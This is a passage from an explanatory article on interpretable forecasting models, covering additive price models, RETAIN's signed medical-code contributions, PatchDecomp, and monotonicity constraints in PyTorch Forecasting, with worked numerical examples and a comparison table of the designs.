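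The forecasts from this simpler structure were no worse than those from less transparent networks. The mean absolute error was 10.41 for Germany and 12.83 for Belgium, compared with 10.63 and 13.43 for a standard quantile network. The curves were similar across five training runs. Forecast demand had a steeper effect on prices in peak hours than in the early morning or late evening.

Correlated inputs remain a problem. If a model of the drinks stall contains two identical price columns, slopes of −10 and 0 give the same forecasts as slopes of +20 and −30. With the second pair, one column appears to raise sales, although a real price change would move both columns and lower sales. Brusaferri and colleagues warn that, more generally, the curves of some inputs can approximate the curve of another. They recommend training several models and asking domain experts to help choose the inputs.

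Other recent models apply the additive idea to different questions about time:

- *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) separates temperature, recent load and seasonal patterns.

For one week in June, its temperature component raised the daytime forecast when the temperature was about 38 °C, and the component fell when the weather cooled from Saturday to Sunday.
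- *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) learns a surface for each input instead of a curve. The surface gives the effect of each value at each delay, so heat today and heat three days ago can have different effects.
- *Interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Feature-Isolated Temporal Attention Mechanism for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) learns a curve for each input and forecast hour. The horizontal axis shows a processed summary of the input, so the analyst still has to work out how a change in a raw input such as temperature affects that summary.

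A purely additive model's main limitation is that it cannot represent interactions. Trained on the function $10ab$, it would learn two flat curves and always predict 0. A partial dependence plot of a more flexible model would also be flat, but the analyst could at least tell from the additive model's large forecast error that something was missing.

### RETAIN combines weights with signed coefficients

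A model can also keep attention weights and add the information about direction that they lack. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, did this for medical records, where each visit contains several codes for diagnoses, drugs or procedures. Their network gives visit $j$ a positive softmax weight $\alpha_j$ and a list of coefficients $\beta_j$, each between −1 and 1. The contribution of code $k$ at that visit is

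$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\left(\beta_j \odot e_k\right) x_{j,k}$$

Here $e_k$ is the code's learned vector, $W$ contains the output layer's coefficients, and $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if the code is present and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number.

Suppose a visit has an attention weight of 0.4, $\beta = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $W = (2, 2)$. A diagnosis with the vector (3, 1) contributes 0.4 × (3 − 1) = +0.8 to the risk score, while a drug with the vector (1, 3) contributes 0.4 × (1 − 3) = −0.8. Both codes share an attention weight, so the opposite signs come from the other factors.

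With this design, RETAIN predicted heart failure almost as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network, scoring 0.8705 against 0.8706 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapts the formula to forecasts of blood glucose, so each contribution is an amount of glucose.

The formula treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, but both depend on the patient's records. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to one patient's record, the drugs had negative contributions and also reduced the positive contributions of two diagnoses. The predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. This drop measures the drugs' full effect on the prediction, while the drugs' own contributions omit their effect on the diagnoses' contributions. Choi and colleagues suggest the result means that proper medication can reduce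 the risk of heart failure, but a change in this model's prediction is not evidence that the drugs work.

*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) applies a related idea to general forecasting. Its model adds up contributions from short stretches of each input series, and its accuracy is comparable to that of other recent forecasters. As with RETAIN, a contribution to one forecast does not show how the forecast would change if the input value were different.

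### Monotonicity constraints impose a direction

A user can set a monotone constraint on a TFT in PyTorch Forecasting by assigning +1 (rising) or −1 (falling) to a numerical input in the forecast period. Training then penalises slopes with the opposite sign. Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar penalty in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*.

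The code in PyTorch Forecasting's *base model* calculates the slope of the forecast with respect to the input, multiplies it by the chosen sign $s$, and replaces positive results with 0. It then averages the results and increases the training loss accordingly:

$$m = \text{mean}\left[\min\left(0,\; s\,\frac{\partial \sum \hat y}{\partial x}\right)\right], \qquad \text{new loss} = \text{loss} \times (1 + 10m^2)$$

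Suppose the user requires discounts to raise the forecast, and four slopes are +2, +1, 0 and −1. Only the negative slope counts, so $m$ is −0.25 and the loss rises by 62.5%. If only one slope in 100 were −1 and the rest were positive, $m$ would be −0.01 and the loss would rise by 0.1%. The penalty therefore discourages wrong slopes but can leave some in place, especially if they are rare.

The sum in the formula covers all forecast steps and quantiles. If a small increase in Friday's discount raises Friday's forecast by 12 and lowers Saturday's by 5, the total is +7 and there is no penalty. So a constraint of +1 does not guarantee that a discount raises the forecast for every day.

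A model can also get around the constraint when inputs are correlated, as a developer explains in a discussion on GitHub. Suppose the seaside stall's forecasting model has two identical price columns and no information about the season. It would normally learn that higher prices go with higher sales. If the user requires a slope of zero or less for one column, the model can set that slope to zero and learn the same positive relationship from the other column.

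Even when a constraint works as intended, the direction of the effect comes from the user. Changing +1 to −1 would push the model towards the opposite effect. A constraint can be useful if the user has good outside evidence, such as a pricing experiment, and wants to prevent implausible forecasts. To find out which direction the data support, the user should also train the model without the constraint and compare both the effect and the accuracy. According to the documentation, constraints also slow down training significantly.

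### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What the user gets | Accuracy in the published test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | Signed contributions of input groups | 1% more error than a transformer on load, 8% less on prices | Each extra group doubles the number of runs |
| Chronos-2 with inputs withheld | Signed contributions of input groups | 4% more error than a transformer trained on 8.75 years of data | Some runs have no past load |
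| Additive price model | A curve for each input | 2% to 5% less error than a standard quantile network | No interactions |
| RETAIN | Signed contributions of individual codes | Equal to a recurrent network | Treats the weights as fixed |
| TFT with constraints | A direction chosen by the user | No comparison available | Does not discover the direction |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the designs, but they suggest that a forecasting model can show which way an input pushes a prediction without losing much accuracy. Only the SHAPformer study included a TFT, which had larger errors than SHAPformer on both real datasets.

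For a decision about one input, such as a price, an additive model is the easiest to use if its forecasts are accurate enough. A retailer could train both an additive model and a TFT on the same data. If their errors are similar, the additive model's price curve gives a simple description of how its forecasts respond to price. If the TFT is much more accurate, it may have found interactions that a single curve would miss. The retailer should then compare the TFT's forecasts at different prices separately for each store and season.
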